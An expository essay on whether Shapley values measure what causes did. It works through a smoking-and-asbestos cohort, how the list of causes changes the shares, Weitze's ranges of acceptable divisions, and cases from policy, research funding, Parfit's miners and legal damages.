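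In the cohort of 1,000 people, smoking has a Shapley value of 19.5 cases and asbestos 14.5, which sum to the excess of 34. Nobody disputes this arithmetic, but there is disagreement about whether the values describe what the exposures did. If they do, they should depend only on what would happen under each combination of the exposures, and we should be able to learn something from them about what would happen if one exposure were absent.

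### Halving the joint cases

Smoking's Shapley value of 19.5 cases is the sum of the 9 cases it produces alone and half of the 21 that need both exposures. But removing either exposure would prevent all 21 of those cases, not half of them.

If smoking gets a fraction w of the 21 joint cases instead of half, its total is 9 + 21w, which ranges from 9 to 30, and asbestos gets the rest of the 34. Smoking's total is larger than asbestos's only if smoking gets more than 8 of the joint cases, and the outcome function doesn't determine whether it should.

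In the cohort, assigning 10.5 of the 21 cases to each exposure doesn't estimate an unknown number, because we already know that all 21 people needed both exposures. Halving would be a reasonable guess in an outbreak where 21 people each fell ill from one of two wells and we had no idea who drank where. Each well would then have a true number of cases, and an investigator might later find that 15 people drank from one well and 6 from the other.

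### Dust and masks

Asbestos harms people who breathe it in, so "working with asbestos" combines two conditions, dust in the air and workers without masks. If masks protect completely, dust adds no cases when workers wear them, going without masks adds no cases when there is no dust, and the two conditions together have the same effect as working with asbestos did before the split.

If we list smoking, dust and the missing mask as three causes, smoking gets the 9 cases it produces alone and a third of the 21 joint cases, or 16 in total. Dust and the missing mask each get half of the 4 cases that asbestos produces alone and a third of the 21, or 9 in total. Asbestos therefore gets 18 cases and overtakes smoking, although the same people fall ill in the same circumstances as before.

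The order of removal explains the change. Ending smoking prevents 30 cases if it comes first and 9 if the asbestos exposure has already ended. Smoking comes first in half of the orders when there are two causes, but in only a third when there are three. In the other two thirds, the asbestos exposure has already ended, because either a mask or clean air is enough to end it. The average therefore falls from (30 + 9)/2 = 19.5 to (30 + 9 + 9)/3 = 16.

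We could also split smoking into two necessary conditions, cigarettes and a lighter, or find more conditions that asbestos exposure needs.

| List of causes | Smoking | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking, asbestos | 19.5 | 14.5 |
| Smoking, dust, no mask | 16 | 18 |
| Cigarettes, lighter, asbestos | 23 | 11 |
| Smoking, and six necessary conditions for asbestos exposure | 12 | 22 |

In general, if we describe smoking as j necessary conditions and asbestos as k, smoking's total is

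9 + 21 × j/(j + k)

We can give smoking any fraction of the joint cases between none and all by choosing j and k. Shapley's rule always splits the 21 equally, but the list of causes determines how many parts there are and how many belong to smoking. So whoever writes the list is still choosing a weight.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a related fault in machine learning, where researchers use Shapley values to estimate how much each input of a predictive model contributed to its output. Adding an input that duplicates another can change the values of all the inputs. Suppose the cohort's records list both asbestos work and membership of an asbestos workers' union, the two always coincide, and the calculation treats either entry as enough to identify an exposed worker. Smoking then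 gets 23, and each of the two entries gets 5.5. Kumar and colleagues point out that two people who audit the same model for fairness could get different results just because only one of them counts the duplicate.

### Causes that can replace each other

Suppose either of two exposures, A and B, is enough to make the same 10 people ill, and a third exposure, C, makes another 4 people ill regardless of A and B. The Shapley values are 5 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C, so A has a larger value than C. But removing A alone would prevent no cases, because B would still make the 10 people ill, while removing C would prevent 4.

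The ranking also depends on how many replacements there are. If a fourth exposure could have made the same 10 people ill, A's value would fall to 3.3, below C's, although there would still be 14 cases.

Removal effects don't fully describe A's effect either. Ferey and Dehez say that holding neither person liable in cases like the two campfires "violates common sense", which is a good objection to using the but-for test to decide who pays. Reporting only that removing A does nothing would be misleading, because A alone causes 10 cases. But we can report both numbers, whereas the Shapley value replaces them with their average, 5, which is not the effect of A in any circumstances.

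The average also conceals what kind of cause it describes.

| Cause | Solo effect | Removal effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two exposures, either of which makes 10 people ill | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| An exposure that makes 5 people ill whatever else happens | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| One of two exposures that make 10 people ill only together | 0 | 10 | 5 |

If we know only that a cause has a Shapley value of 5, we can't tell whether removing it would prevent 0, 5 or 10 cases. If the causes are additive, removing it would prevent 5.

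Kumar and colleagues make a similar point with an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton. Beetles of one species grow unusually long wings at certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. If a beetle has both, Lipton thinks the temperature explains its wings better than either mutation does, because only the temperature was necessary. Shapley values also rank the temperature first, giving it 2/3 and each mutation 1/6. But you can't tell from the 1/6 that the wings would have grown just as long without that mutation.

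### Which conditions must causes meet?

Defenders of Shapley values can answer that 19.5 and 14.5 are provably the only numbers that meet Shapley's four conditions. But this leaves open whether the amounts of an outcome due to each cause have to meet those conditions.

The condition that a cause which never adds anything gets nothing is hard to object to, because something that makes no difference in any combination of circumstances had no effect on the outcome. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, Sun and Sundararajan (2011) study how to divide a change in a quantity among the variables behind it, and they call this condition "very natural".

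The condition about combining two games is more controversial. Kumar and colleagues quote the game theorists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, who called it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent" as the others. They add that the sum of two games has no obvious meaning, but it does have one when the outcome is a number of cases, since we can add up the cases in two towns. Kumar and colleagues also show that a defender of Shapley values needs the condition, because without it a rule could split the total equally among all the causes that have any effect. The two taps that supplied 70 and 30 litres would then get 50 each.

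The condition that interchangeable causes get equal shares has weaker support. It is reasonable if the outcome function contains everything relevant to the shares, but two causes can be interchangeable in that function and still differ in other ways, such as when they act. Giving more of the 21 joint cases to the later cause would not contradict any entry in the table. Equal shares are a natural choice when there is no reason to favor either cause, but the lack of a reason is not evidence that they contributed equally.

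Ordinary causal effects meet all three of these conditions. A cause that never adds anything has a solo effect and a removal effect of zero, interchangeable causes have equal effects, and effects on two outcomes add up. But solo effects and removal effects do not always sum to the whole, so requiring that sum rules them out and leaves only Shapley values.

But numbers have to sum to the whole only if they are shares of it. The theorem shows that if an outcome has shares and they meet the other three conditions, those shares are the Shapley values. Hall disputes whether outcomes have shares, and can do so while accepting the theorem.

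Sun and Sundararajan include the additivity requirement in their definition of the problem, before they state any conditions. In their example, a firm's spending on foreign goods is the quantity it buys times the price times the exchange rate. The quantity rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. A method based on the rate at which spending changes with each variable attributes 18 to the quantity, 82.5 to the price and 30 to the exchange rate. Sun and Sundararajan reject the method because these amounts sum to 130.5 rather than 86, which makes them "difficult to interpret practically".

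But each amount has a simple interpretation. If the firm had bought 4 units instead of 5, it would have spent 18 less. It would have spent 82.5 less at the old price and 30 less at the old exchange rate. These removal effects sum to 130.5 rather than 86, which is a problem only for someone who assumes that each part of the 86 belongs to one variable. The Shapley values of 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1 do sum to 86, but none of them is the amount the firm would have saved by reversing one change, no matter which of the other changes had happened.

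When causes vary in amount, even Sun and Sundararajan's conditions do not always single out one answer. They prove that only one method meets the conditions if the outcome is a sum of products of the variables, possibly with a separate term for each variable, and they show that several methods can meet them for other outcomes. The range of Sober's cannon is one of these other outcomes, because it depends on the square of the muzzle velocity. If we start from zero velocity and zero angle, switch them on one at a time and average over the two orders, each gets half of the range. If we instead raise both steadily to 100 metres per second and 45 degrees, and credit each with what it adds on the way, the velocity gets 81 per cent and the angle 19. Both methods generalise Shapley's rule and meet the conditions.

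### A random order of removal

Defenders of Shapley values have a better reply that does not rely on the conditions. Suppose a government is going to end both exposures in the cohort and tosses a coin to decide which to end first. Ending smoking prevents 30 cases if it comes first and 9 if it comes second, so the expected number before the toss is 19.5. This is a true causal claim, and it doesn't require dividing the 21 joint cases.

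It also explains the sum without presupposing shares. Ferguson and colleagues stress that sequential attributable fractions add up to the joint fraction because of how they are defined. Each removal starts from the situation the last one left, so the steps add up to the whole change in any order, and they still do when averaged over the orders.

This reply shows that a Shapley value can answer a causal question. But that question is about a procedure that includes a coin toss, and few people who ask how many cancers are due to smoking have such a procedure in mind. In any actual sequence, ending smoking would prevent either 30 cases or 9.

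The coin also has to be fair. If the government is 90 per cent likely to ban asbestos first, the expected number of cases that ending smoking would prevent is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 30 = 11.1. Weitze argues more generally that a researcher averaging over sequences could reasonably give more weight to those they find more plausible.

Epidemiologists disagree about how much averaging achieves. *Approaches to quantify the contribution of multiple anemia risk factors*, a study of anaemia in women and children, argues that letting the order influence the estimate may seem arbitrary and that averaging resolves this. Averaging removes the need to choose one order, but it requires a choice of weights instead. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* quotes an objection from Rowe and colleagues that such estimates "assume complete elimination of one risk factor",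 which real health programmes rarely achieve.

Some researchers who favor Shapley values still don't treat all orders alike when interventions have a real order. *Quantifying averted burden from infectious disease control policies*, a dissertation on HIV in children in sub-Saharan Africa and malaria in Uganda, calls the Shapley value the preferred way to divide the benefits of several policies. But it introduces a "sequential" version for policies that started at different times and have overlapping effects. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* similarly suggests that sequential fractions may be the relevant ones if health interventions will be introduced one after another.

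Ferguson and colleagues define "removing" a risk factor as comparing the population with a hypothetical one in which the factor was always absent, not as ending the exposure at some date. The orders of removal are therefore not sequences of events, since nobody can live first in a population that has always been free of smoking and then in one that has always been free of asbestos as well. On this definition, tossing a coin to pick the order only selects between two ways of listing the same comparisons, not between two policies that a government could carry out.

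Random orders are also just one way to average a cause's effects. To average smoking's effect, we could instead toss one coin to decide whether dust is present and another to decide whether the mask is missing. Smoking adds 30 cases when both conditions are present, which happens a quarter of the time, and 9 otherwise, so its expected effect is (9 + 9 + 9 + 30)/4 = 14.25 cases. The same calculation gives 7.25 each for dust and the missing mask, and the three numbers sum to 28.75 instead of 34. This average, which game theorists associate with the *Banzhaf index*, a measure of voting power, describes a procedure just as real as a random order. People prefer random orders because the results sum to the whole, so the preference again depends on wanting to divide the outcome into shares.

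We could instead weight the combinations by how often they actually occur. In the region with 100,000 people, where 200 of the 20,000 smokers also work with asbestos, ending smoking would prevent about 184 cases, or 9.2 per 1,000 smokers. This is the average effect on these smokers. It also averages over different circumstances, with 99 per cent of the weight on smokers who have no asbestos exposure. The Shapley value of 19.5 would be the right average only if half of the smokers worked with asbestos.

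Some researchers decline to interpret Shapley values causally. *Structural limits of single-barrier reform in algorithmic recourse* simulates people who must get past eleven barriers, such as not knowing their legal rights, to have an automated decision corrected. With all the barriers in place, only 0.0018 per cent succeed, and removing any single barrier makes almost no difference. The barriers' Shapley values are nonetheless fairly even, with the largest at 11.0 per cent. This is because people in the model have to get past every barrier, much as a rectangle's length and width each get half of its area. The study presents the values as an allocation under the model, "not as a causal claim".

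### Fixing the list of causes and repairing the inputs

The example of dust and masks shows that the Shapley value depends on the list of causes, but a defender can reply that the problem often determines the list. In a lawsuit involving two companies and one smoker, the court divides the damages among those three parties, and nobody counts a company's dust and its failure to supply masks as separate defendants. In Sun and Sundararajan's example, the manufacturing department controls the quantity the firm buys and the purchasing department negotiates the price, so the firm has a reason to treat quantity and price as separate variables when it calculates bonuses.

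This reply works for money, where the people who will pay or receive it make up the list, but studies of disease have no such list. The Global Burden of Disease study has added many risk factors since it began, and researchers could count diet as one factor or as many. If the study used Shapley values, splitting one factor into several could change smoking's value even if people smoked as much as before and we knew nothing new about tobacco. Smoking's attributable fraction wouldn't change, because it is a removal effect and the number of cases without smoking does not depend on how we describe the other causes.

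A defender could also group the conditions, so that dust and the missing mask count as one cause. This restores 19.5 and 14.5, but the defender then has to explain why these two conditions belong together. The reason can't be that both are necessary for the same cases, since smoking is also necessary for 21 of them.

Another reply is that the problem lies in the formula's inputs. The do-Shapley value of Jung and colleagues, which uses the results of interventions instead of patterns in the records, removes some of the difficulties. Enrolling people in the asbestos workers' union would not give them cancer, so the duplicate entry gets a value of zero and smoking's value returns from 23 to 19.5. But dust and missing masks are both real causes, so interventions would not rule out either one, and the do-Shapley values for smoking, dust and the missing mask are still 16, 9 and 9.

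Causal versions of the Shapley value also differ from each other when one cause acts through another. In the earlier example, a poor diet causes 2 deaths directly and 3 more by raising blood pressure.

| Rule | Diet | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Hold blood pressure fixed when changing the diet, and average over both orders | 2 | 3 |
| Let blood pressure respond to the diet, and average over both orders | 3.5 | 1.5 |
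| Let blood pressure respond, and use only the order in which diet comes first | 5 | 0 |

Weitze points out that the first two rules give the same answer only when neither cause acts through the other. Both use accurate information about what would happen under an intervention, but they give different answers about which cause killed more people. Such information ensures that only real causes get credit, but it does not determine how much each one gets.

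### Weitze's range

Weitze, who recommends reporting a range that covers every acceptable division, also sets out what makes a division acceptable. He considers two causes, the first of which may affect whether the second occurs, and lists four properties that a causal division of their combined effect should have:

- *Linearity*: if two outcomes add up, so do the amounts that a cause gets for them, and changing the units (from dollars to cents, say) changes the amounts in proportion.
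- *No Credit for No Effect*: a cause gets nothing if it was absent or made no difference.
- *No Blame for No Harm*: a cause that always helps cannot get a negative amount.
- *Symmetry of Causal Changes*: if a cause gets credit for bringing about another cause, it must get the corresponding blame for preventing one.

He then proves that the divisions with these properties are exactly those that give each cause its own effect plus any part of each joint effect. When neither cause affects the other, there is only one joint effect, the interaction. For the cohort, the divisions are

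smoking = 9 + 21λ
asbestos = 4 + 21(1 − λ)

where λ is any number from 0 to 1. Smoking's range is therefore 9 to 30 cases, the same as we got by changing the weight on the joint cases. No Blame for No Harm is what keeps λ between 0 and 1. Without it, a division could give smoking more than all of the joint cases and make up the difference by subtracting cases from asbestos.

Weitze's list omits Shapley's condition that interchangeable causes get equal shares, so a range of values for λ remains. Adding the condition would force λ to be a half. Weitze regards the half-and-half split as one acceptable summary among infinitely many. But his properties do exclude some popular rules, including the one that credits a sale to the last advertisement the customer saw, because that rule can credit an advertisement that had no effect.

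Like Sun and Sundararajan, Weitze requires the parts to sum to the whole, as part of his definition of a decomposition, so Hall could object that the range gives answers to a question that has none. But the limits of the cohort's ranges don't depend on that requirement, since they are the solo and removal effects. The numbers between them also have a causal reading, in terms of the government's coin. If smoking has a probability λ of being the first exposure to end, the expected number of cases that ending it would prevent is 9 + 21λ. So 19.5 answers a causal question in the same sense as 11.1 does, and the range shows how much the answer depends on the question.

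Weitze distinguishes this range from ordinary uncertainty. A confidence interval is wide because the data are consistent with several answers to one question. His range can be wide even when the data determine every answer exactly, because each division is the answer to a different question.

The range also works better for the other two difficulties. Weitze's theorem covers only two causes, but we can extend the idea by dividing each joint effect in any proportions among the causes that produce it. Smoking's range then stays at 9 to 30 when we replace asbestos with dust and a missing mask, because its solo effect and removal effect are unchanged. In the example with replaceable exposures, C gets exactly 4 cases, while A could get anything from 0 to 10. The ranges show that only C's number is settled, whereas the single values of 5 and 4 suggested that A was slightly more important than C.

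A range can be too wide to be useful, and Weitze reports wide ranges for a published experiment on how the framing of an issue affects people's opinions. The range can also be hard to measure. For diet and blood pressure, researchers may need to know what would happen to people who ate well but had the blood pressure a poor diet would have given them. No experiment can show this directly, because nobody can observe the same person on both diets at once. Weitze proves that experiments alone cannot determine the range in general, but suitable experiments can if the average joint effects all point in the same direction, for example if diet raises blood pressure, high blood pressure kills, and each makes the other more dangerous.

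## Do decisions need shares?

Suppose that a government could end smoking, asbestos work or both in the cohort of 1,000 people, and that the money for each ban would prevent 10 cases of illness if spent on another health programme (an invented figure). The government could work out the best choice from the entries of the outcome function alone.

| Choice | Lung cancers prevented | Illness the money could have prevented elsewhere | Net gain |
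|---|---|---|---|
| End neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| End asbestos exposure | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| End smoking | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| End both | 34 | 20 | 14 |

On these figures, the government should pay only for the smoking ban. The Shapley values of 19.5 and 14.5 are both above 10, which wrongly suggests paying for both bans. The two removal effects are misleading in the same way if considered separately, because ending asbestos exposure prevents only 4 more cases once smoking has ended. The government has to compare whole policies, which doesn't require assigning shares.

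The epidemiologists Chen and Lee think that decisions need shares. They give the examples of a policymaker comparing programmes that would each remove a different exposure, and a court dividing responsibility for a disease. But the policymaker needs to know what each programme would prevent, alone and combined with the others, and those numbers need not add up to the whole. The court's need for shares is more plausible, because it has a fixed sum to divide.

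### From attribution to prediction

As with malaria, a minister may not be able to predict what would happen without a disease from the number of deaths assigned to it. Woodward argues that such predictions are reliable only under strong assumptions of independence, which often fail. Roughly, these assumptions require that removing one disease leaves the others unchanged.

Wang illustrates the argument with older people who have type 2 diabetes and are also at risk of falling. Someone cured of diabetes might still die from a fall in the same period. Suppose that a country's statistics assign 100 deaths over five years to diabetes, and that 40 of these people would otherwise have died from a fall within the five years. A cure would then prevent 60 deaths in those five years. Statistics that give each death one cause do not show how many people would have died from a fall anyway.

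In Wang's other example, a new drug for lung cancer would prevent deaths from lung cancer, while a campaign against smoking would also prevent other cancers and heart disease. The effect of reducing lung cancer therefore depends on how we reduce it, even if we know exactly how many people die of it.

Attributing deaths to exposures instead of diseases does not remove the difficulty. Cox (2021), in *Thinking about Causation*, argues that attributable fractions and burdens of disease often fail to estimate how many cases removing an exposure would prevent. One reason is timing, since the attributable burden can be larger than the avoidable burden, as it is for lead.

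| | Exposure that does harm decades later | Exposure that does harm at once |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths this year attributable to it | 1,000 | 600 |
| Deaths over the next ten years that ending it now would prevent | 1,500 | 6,000 |

A minister who ranks the exposures by attributable deaths would act on the slow one first and prevent only a quarter as many deaths in the next ten years as acting on the other first would. Over fifty years, starting with the slow one might prevent more. The minister needs a forecast of the deaths each choice would prevent, so a more exact division of this year's deaths would not help.

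### Funding research in proportion to burden

The share of deaths or DALYs assigned to each disease might still be useful for dividing a research budget, since these shares sum to 100 per cent, as shares of a budget do. The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed a "fair-share principle": leaving aside how tractable each disease is, research on it should be proportional to the suffering it causes. He was responding to the finding that less than 10 per cent of world spending on health research went to conditions responsible for 90 per cent of the disease burden.

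Wang, who criticizes the principle, points out that it is incomplete unless it specifies which budget it applies to. Kitcher and a colleague compared global research spending with deaths and concluded that malaria and tuberculosis were underfunded. Stuckler and colleagues compared the World Health Organization's budget with the burden of disease and concluded that it was heavily skewed towards infectious diseases, which received 87 per cent of the money and caused less than 15 per cent of the burden. The same kind of comparison therefore supports spending more on infections in the global research budget and less in the WHO's.

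Wang has further objections:

- In 2019, back and neck pain accounted for 3.37 per cent of global DALYs, and malaria and tuberculosis together for 3.8 per cent. The principle would give them almost equal funding, although a typical case of malaria is far worse than a typical bad back.
- Some promising research is very expensive, so equal spending on two diseases can produce very unequal benefits.
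- Road injuries would receive 2 to 3 per cent of the health research budget, although safer roads and lower speed limits might do more good.
- Almost a quarter of British health research funding goes to work that is not about any one disease, such as building biobanks, and the principle gives no guidance on how much to reserve for it.

These objections would hold even if the causes of death were additive and the shares were undisputed. As other critics quoted by Wang put it, measures of burden describe the problem, whereas setting priorities is about solutions. A funder who wants to reduce suffering should spend an extra million pounds on a disease with 1 per cent of the burden rather than one with 10 per cent if the money would prevent more suffering there.

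The best defence of the principle is that it can reveal large mistakes. Kitcher wrote that many diseases of poor people get about one hundredth of their fair share of research. If so, it hardly matters whether we count 100 deaths under HIV or under tuberculosis, because neither choice could explain a hundredfold gap. Wang also rejects using the principle as a rough starting point, arguing that people may stop thinking once they have tidy percentages. That seems too strict if funders use a large gap only as a reason to investigate.

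### Parfit's miners

Shares can also mislead someone who is deciding what to do alongside other people. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) rejects what he calls the share-of-the-total view, which credits each person who helps produce a benefit with an equal part of it. His counterexample, quoted in the magazine Philosophy Now, involves 100 miners trapped in a flooding shaft. Four people standing on a platform would be heavy enough to raise the lift and save all the miners. Five people are available, and one of them, whom we can call Ann, could instead save ten other people elsewhere by herself. If she does, the fifth person will take her place on the platform.

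If Ann joins the rescue, her equal share of the 100 lives is 25, which is more than the 10 she could save elsewhere, so on the share-of-the-total view she should join. But the others will save the miners without her, so if she goes elsewhere, 110 people will live instead of 100.

A Shapley value does not help if Ann calculates it for the miners' rescue alone. The group can raise the lift once the fourth person arrives. Each of the five comes fourth in a fifth of the possible orders of arrival, so each has a Shapley value of 20, which is still more than 10.

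Defenders of Shapley values can reply that this is the wrong game, because the worth of a group should be the most lives its members could save with *all* the actions open to them, including Ann's trip elsewhere. The number of lives she adds then depends on how many of the others are already in the group.

| Others already in the group | Lives they could save | Lives they could save with Ann | What Ann adds |
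|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 110 | 10 |

Ann is equally likely to find 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 others there, so her Shapley value is (10 + 10 + 10 + 100 + 10)/5 = 28. The other four get 20.5 each, and the five values sum to 110.

This reply removes the bad advice, since the group can reach 110 only if Ann goes elsewhere. But we had to find the best plan, and so Ann's best action, before we could calculate her value. The 28 may be a reasonable measure of the credit she deserves, but we don't use it to decide what she should do.

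Shares can also make someone leave when they should stay. In another of Parfit's cases, four rescuers are all needed to save 100 miners, nobody else is available, and one of the four could save 50 people elsewhere. That rescuer's equal share and Shapley value are both 25 lives, so both favour leaving, but then the 100 miners die. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* also considers what would happen without each person's contribution, in the case of charity. If a life would have been lost without your gift, you are responsible for saving a whole life, and so is everyone else whose contribution was necessary. Such claims sum to more than the lives saved, as removal effects often do, but this is a problem only if someone adds them up.

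Judging an act by the difference it makes also has a difficulty. Suppose two of the five rescuers could each save ten people elsewhere. If each leaves, expecting the other to stay, only three people remain on the platform and the miners die. Parfit handles such cases by holding that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if the act makes no difference by itself. The two rescuers should therefore consider the combined effect of their choices, which also requires no shares. If only one of them leaves, 110 people are saved, compared with 20 if both leave.

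### Donors with a common aim

Donors often face the rescuers' problem without knowing what the others will do. David's post *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* appeared on a forum for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. Like Sempere, David thinks such donors should use Shapley values. Charities that give away bed nets depend on health officials for data on malaria, on local partners to distribute the nets and on someone else to pay for the distribution. A donor who claims to have saved a life for $5,000 takes credit for all of their work.

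David also gives an example with three teams trying to develop a vaccine, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of success. Each team has a 12.5 per cent chance of being the only one to succeed. If every team values its project at 12.5 per cent of the benefit, the three values sum to 37.5 per cent, although the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5 per cent. David worries that all three teams might then decide that their own project isn't worth the cost.

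A commenter on the post suggested supposing that a vaccine is worth 8 units and that each attempt costs 2.

| Teams that try | Chance of a vaccine | Expected benefit | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 7 | 6 | 1 |

A team that expects both others to try would add 1 unit at a cost of 2, so it should stay out. If all three reason this way, nobody tries and the gain is zero. The commenter replied that the teams would then have been wrong about each other, and that a team that expects the others to stay out should try, because it would add 4 units at a cost of 2.

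Shapley values do not lead to the best result either. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, calculated that if all three teams try, the net gain is 1 and each team's Shapley value is a third. Because this is positive, every team that follows its Shapley value goes ahead, and the net gain is 1 instead of 2. Grilo answered that a positive value only shows that trying is better than doing nothing, and that a team should also compare trying with other uses of the money. The first commenter's solution was for the teams to talk to each other and use the table to agree how many of them should try.

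David replied that cooperation of this kind isn't always possible, and that big donors can't treat other people's choices as fixed, because others respond to what the donors do. He has a good point about donors, but that is a reason to predict those responses. He concedes that Shapley values require information about other people's strategies that donors don't have. As Grilo pointed out, if everyone else has already decided, the Shapley value of the one person who still has a choice is the difference they make.

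### Dividing a bill

Some decisions require numbers that sum to a total. A victim should receive compensation only once, and a builder needs to be paid the full amount and no more.

Courts can often decide who is liable without assigning shares. *Causation in the Law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that when several people's acts were each necessary for a harm, English-speaking countries commonly hold every one of them liable for all of it. In criminal law, two people who together cause a death can each be fully responsible for it. Shares become necessary when those held liable divide the damages among themselves, which is the situation for which Ferey and Dehez recommend Shapley values. Courts then consider how much each party was at fault and how strong the causal connection was. The causal connection matters most in cases of strict liability, where people have to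 pay even if they did nothing wrong. Hall's argument raises the most difficulty for these cases, because if the causes interact there may be no fact about how much of the harm each party caused.

People can divide a bill fairly even if there is no fact about how much of it is due to each of them. Suppose that two villages each need a water pipe. A pipe would cost £60,000 for the first village alone, £40,000 for the second alone, and £70,000 for both. Any division that charges the first village between £30,000 and £60,000 leaves neither village worse off than if it built its own pipe. The Shapley value charges the first village £45,000, which gives each village half of the £30,000 they save by cooperating. The first village would pay £42,000 if the charges were in proportion to the separate costs. The villages can choose either division, or toss a coin to decide.

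Payments meant to change behaviour may not need to sum to the harm. Legal economists regard liability as a way to prevent harm by giving people incentives, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose that two factories release chemicals that are harmless separately but together do £10 million of damage, and that either factory could stop for £6 million. If a court divides the damages equally, each factory pays £5 million, which is cheaper than stopping, so both carry on unless they strike a deal. If each had to pay the full £10 million whenever the damage occurred, one factory would have reason to stop, and the total cost would fall from £10 million to £6 million. If the damage did occur, the factories would pay £20 million in total, of which the victims would receive only £10 million, and the rest would have to go to the state as a fine.

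A fair rule for damages still needs some causal basis. It would be unfair to charge a company whose asbestos never reached the worker, and hard to justify charging any company for more harm than its absence would have prevented, except when several causes were each enough to produce the harm. The solo and removal effects, or Weitze's range, can set these limits. Between them, a court can base its decision on fault, fairness or ability to pay, as long as it does not present the result as a measurement.

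### Listing the joint cases separately

Researchers who do not know what decisions their readers face can report joint causes without dividing the interaction. The most complete way is to publish the whole outcome function, as Pearce and Greenland do with the cohort's four numbers. Readers can then work out the effect of any policy, including both bans together. But a dozen risk factors have thousands of combinations, and most combinations include too few people to estimate the risk well.

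Lee and Wu (2023), in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, propose a list that sums to 100 per cent and gives the interaction its own line. Their example is deaths from oral cancer among Taiwanese men, some of whom smoke, chew betel quid (a stimulant made with areca nut) or do both. In the data they use, 46 per cent of the men do neither, 35 per cent only smoke, 2 per cent only chew and 17 per cent do both. Compared with men who do neither, the death rate is 2.09 times as high for those who only smoke, 3.81 times for those who only chew and 9.49 times for those who do both. The average rate across all men is therefore

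0.46 × 1 + 0.35 × 2.09 + 0.02 × 3.81 + 0.17 × 9.49 = 2.88

times the rate for men who do neither. Lee and Wu then divide this 2.88 into four parts.

| Part | Calculation | Percentage of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Neither habit | 1 / 2.88 | 34.7 |
| Smoking without the help of betel quid | 0.52 × 1.09 / 2.88 | 19.7 |
| Betel quid without the help of smoking | 0.19 × 2.81 / 2.88 | 18.5 |
| Smoking and betel quid together | 0.17 × 4.59 / 2.88 | 27.1 |

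The 0.52 and 0.19 are the proportions of men who smoke and who chew, whether or not they also do the other. The 4.59 is the interaction, 9.49 − 2.09 − 3.81 + 1. A health minister can find the share of deaths a policy would prevent by adding up the lines it would remove. Ending betel chewing would prevent 18.5 + 27.1 = 45.6 per cent of the deaths, ending smoking would prevent 46.8 per cent, and ending both would prevent 65.3 per cent.

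Lee and Wu also apply the method to deaths from oesophageal cancer worldwide. The attributable fractions for smoking, alcohol, high body mass index, a diet low in fruit and chewing tobacco sum to 115.8 per cent. In their list, 41.9 per cent of the deaths are due to only one of these factors, about 33 per cent to combinations of two or more, and 25.4 per cent to none of them. The 16 lines that include smoking add up to its attributable fraction of 39.1 per cent. But five factors already require 32 lines, so the list becomes unwieldy almost as quickly as the full outcome function.

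The method depends on assumptions that Lee and Wu call difficult to check. They assume that neither exposure ever prevents the disease, that each combination of causes produces it at the same rate in everyone, and that the population's habits are stable. They also assume that two separate causes never produce the disease in the same person at the same instant. This rules out the people whom either exposure would have made ill, who complicated the meaning of the cohort's interaction. The calculation for oesophageal cancer further assumes that risks multiply and that the exposures are independent. Lee and Wu leave the division of the interaction among its causes to further study, which on Hall's view could not settle it.

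"Interaction" can also mean different things in different lists. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* includes a hypothetical example with 42 cases, of which the method assigns 14 to two risk factors separately and 8 to their interaction. People with both factors have 8 *fewer* cases than the separate effects would predict. Removing both factors would prevent the 8 interaction cases, but removing only one would not. In Lee and Wu's list, by contrast, the interaction is the extra harm the two exposures do together.

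### Stating the rule of division

If a court needs a single share for each cause, it can at least say how much the shares depend on the rule used to assign them. This is easy to check with the method of Luo and colleagues, which averages over the possible causal types of a worker with lung cancer. They assume that neither smoking nor asbestos ever prevents cancer, that neither exposure affects the other, and that there is no confounding.

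The data do not determine how common each type is. In the Hilt data, between 67 and 79 per cent of such patients needed both exposures, and either would have been enough for up to 12 per cent. Luo and colleagues can still calculate exact shares under their equal rule, which splits responsibility in half for both of these types. For each additional patient for whom either exposure was enough, there must be one more who needed both, one fewer for whom only smoking mattered and one fewer for whom only asbestos mattered. Smoking therefore gains two half shares and loses one whole share, so its total does not change.

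Luo and colleagues also apply three other rules to the same data. One assigns part of the responsibility to the patient's background risk, and the other two give more weight to smoking or the workplace.

| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 51.8% | 45.6% | 2.7% |
| Larger share for the background | 32.6% | 30.1% | 37.4% |
| Leaning towards smoking | 61–62% | 35–36% | 2.4% |
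| Leaning towards the workplace | 40–41% | 56–57% | 2.4% |

The last two rows give ranges because the effects of the unknown types no longer cancel out. These ranges are only about one percentage point wide, whereas changing the rule can move smoking's share by 30 points and give either exposure the larger share. The rule that assigns more responsibility to the workplace attributes to asbestos 20 per cent of the responsibility for cancers that smoking alone would have caused, on the grounds that the employer created a hazard.

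When Luo and colleagues raise the risk due to asbestos alone from 0.67 to 4.00 per cent and leave the other risks unchanged, asbestos ranks first under all four rules. Its share still ranges from 45 to 88 per cent across the rules.
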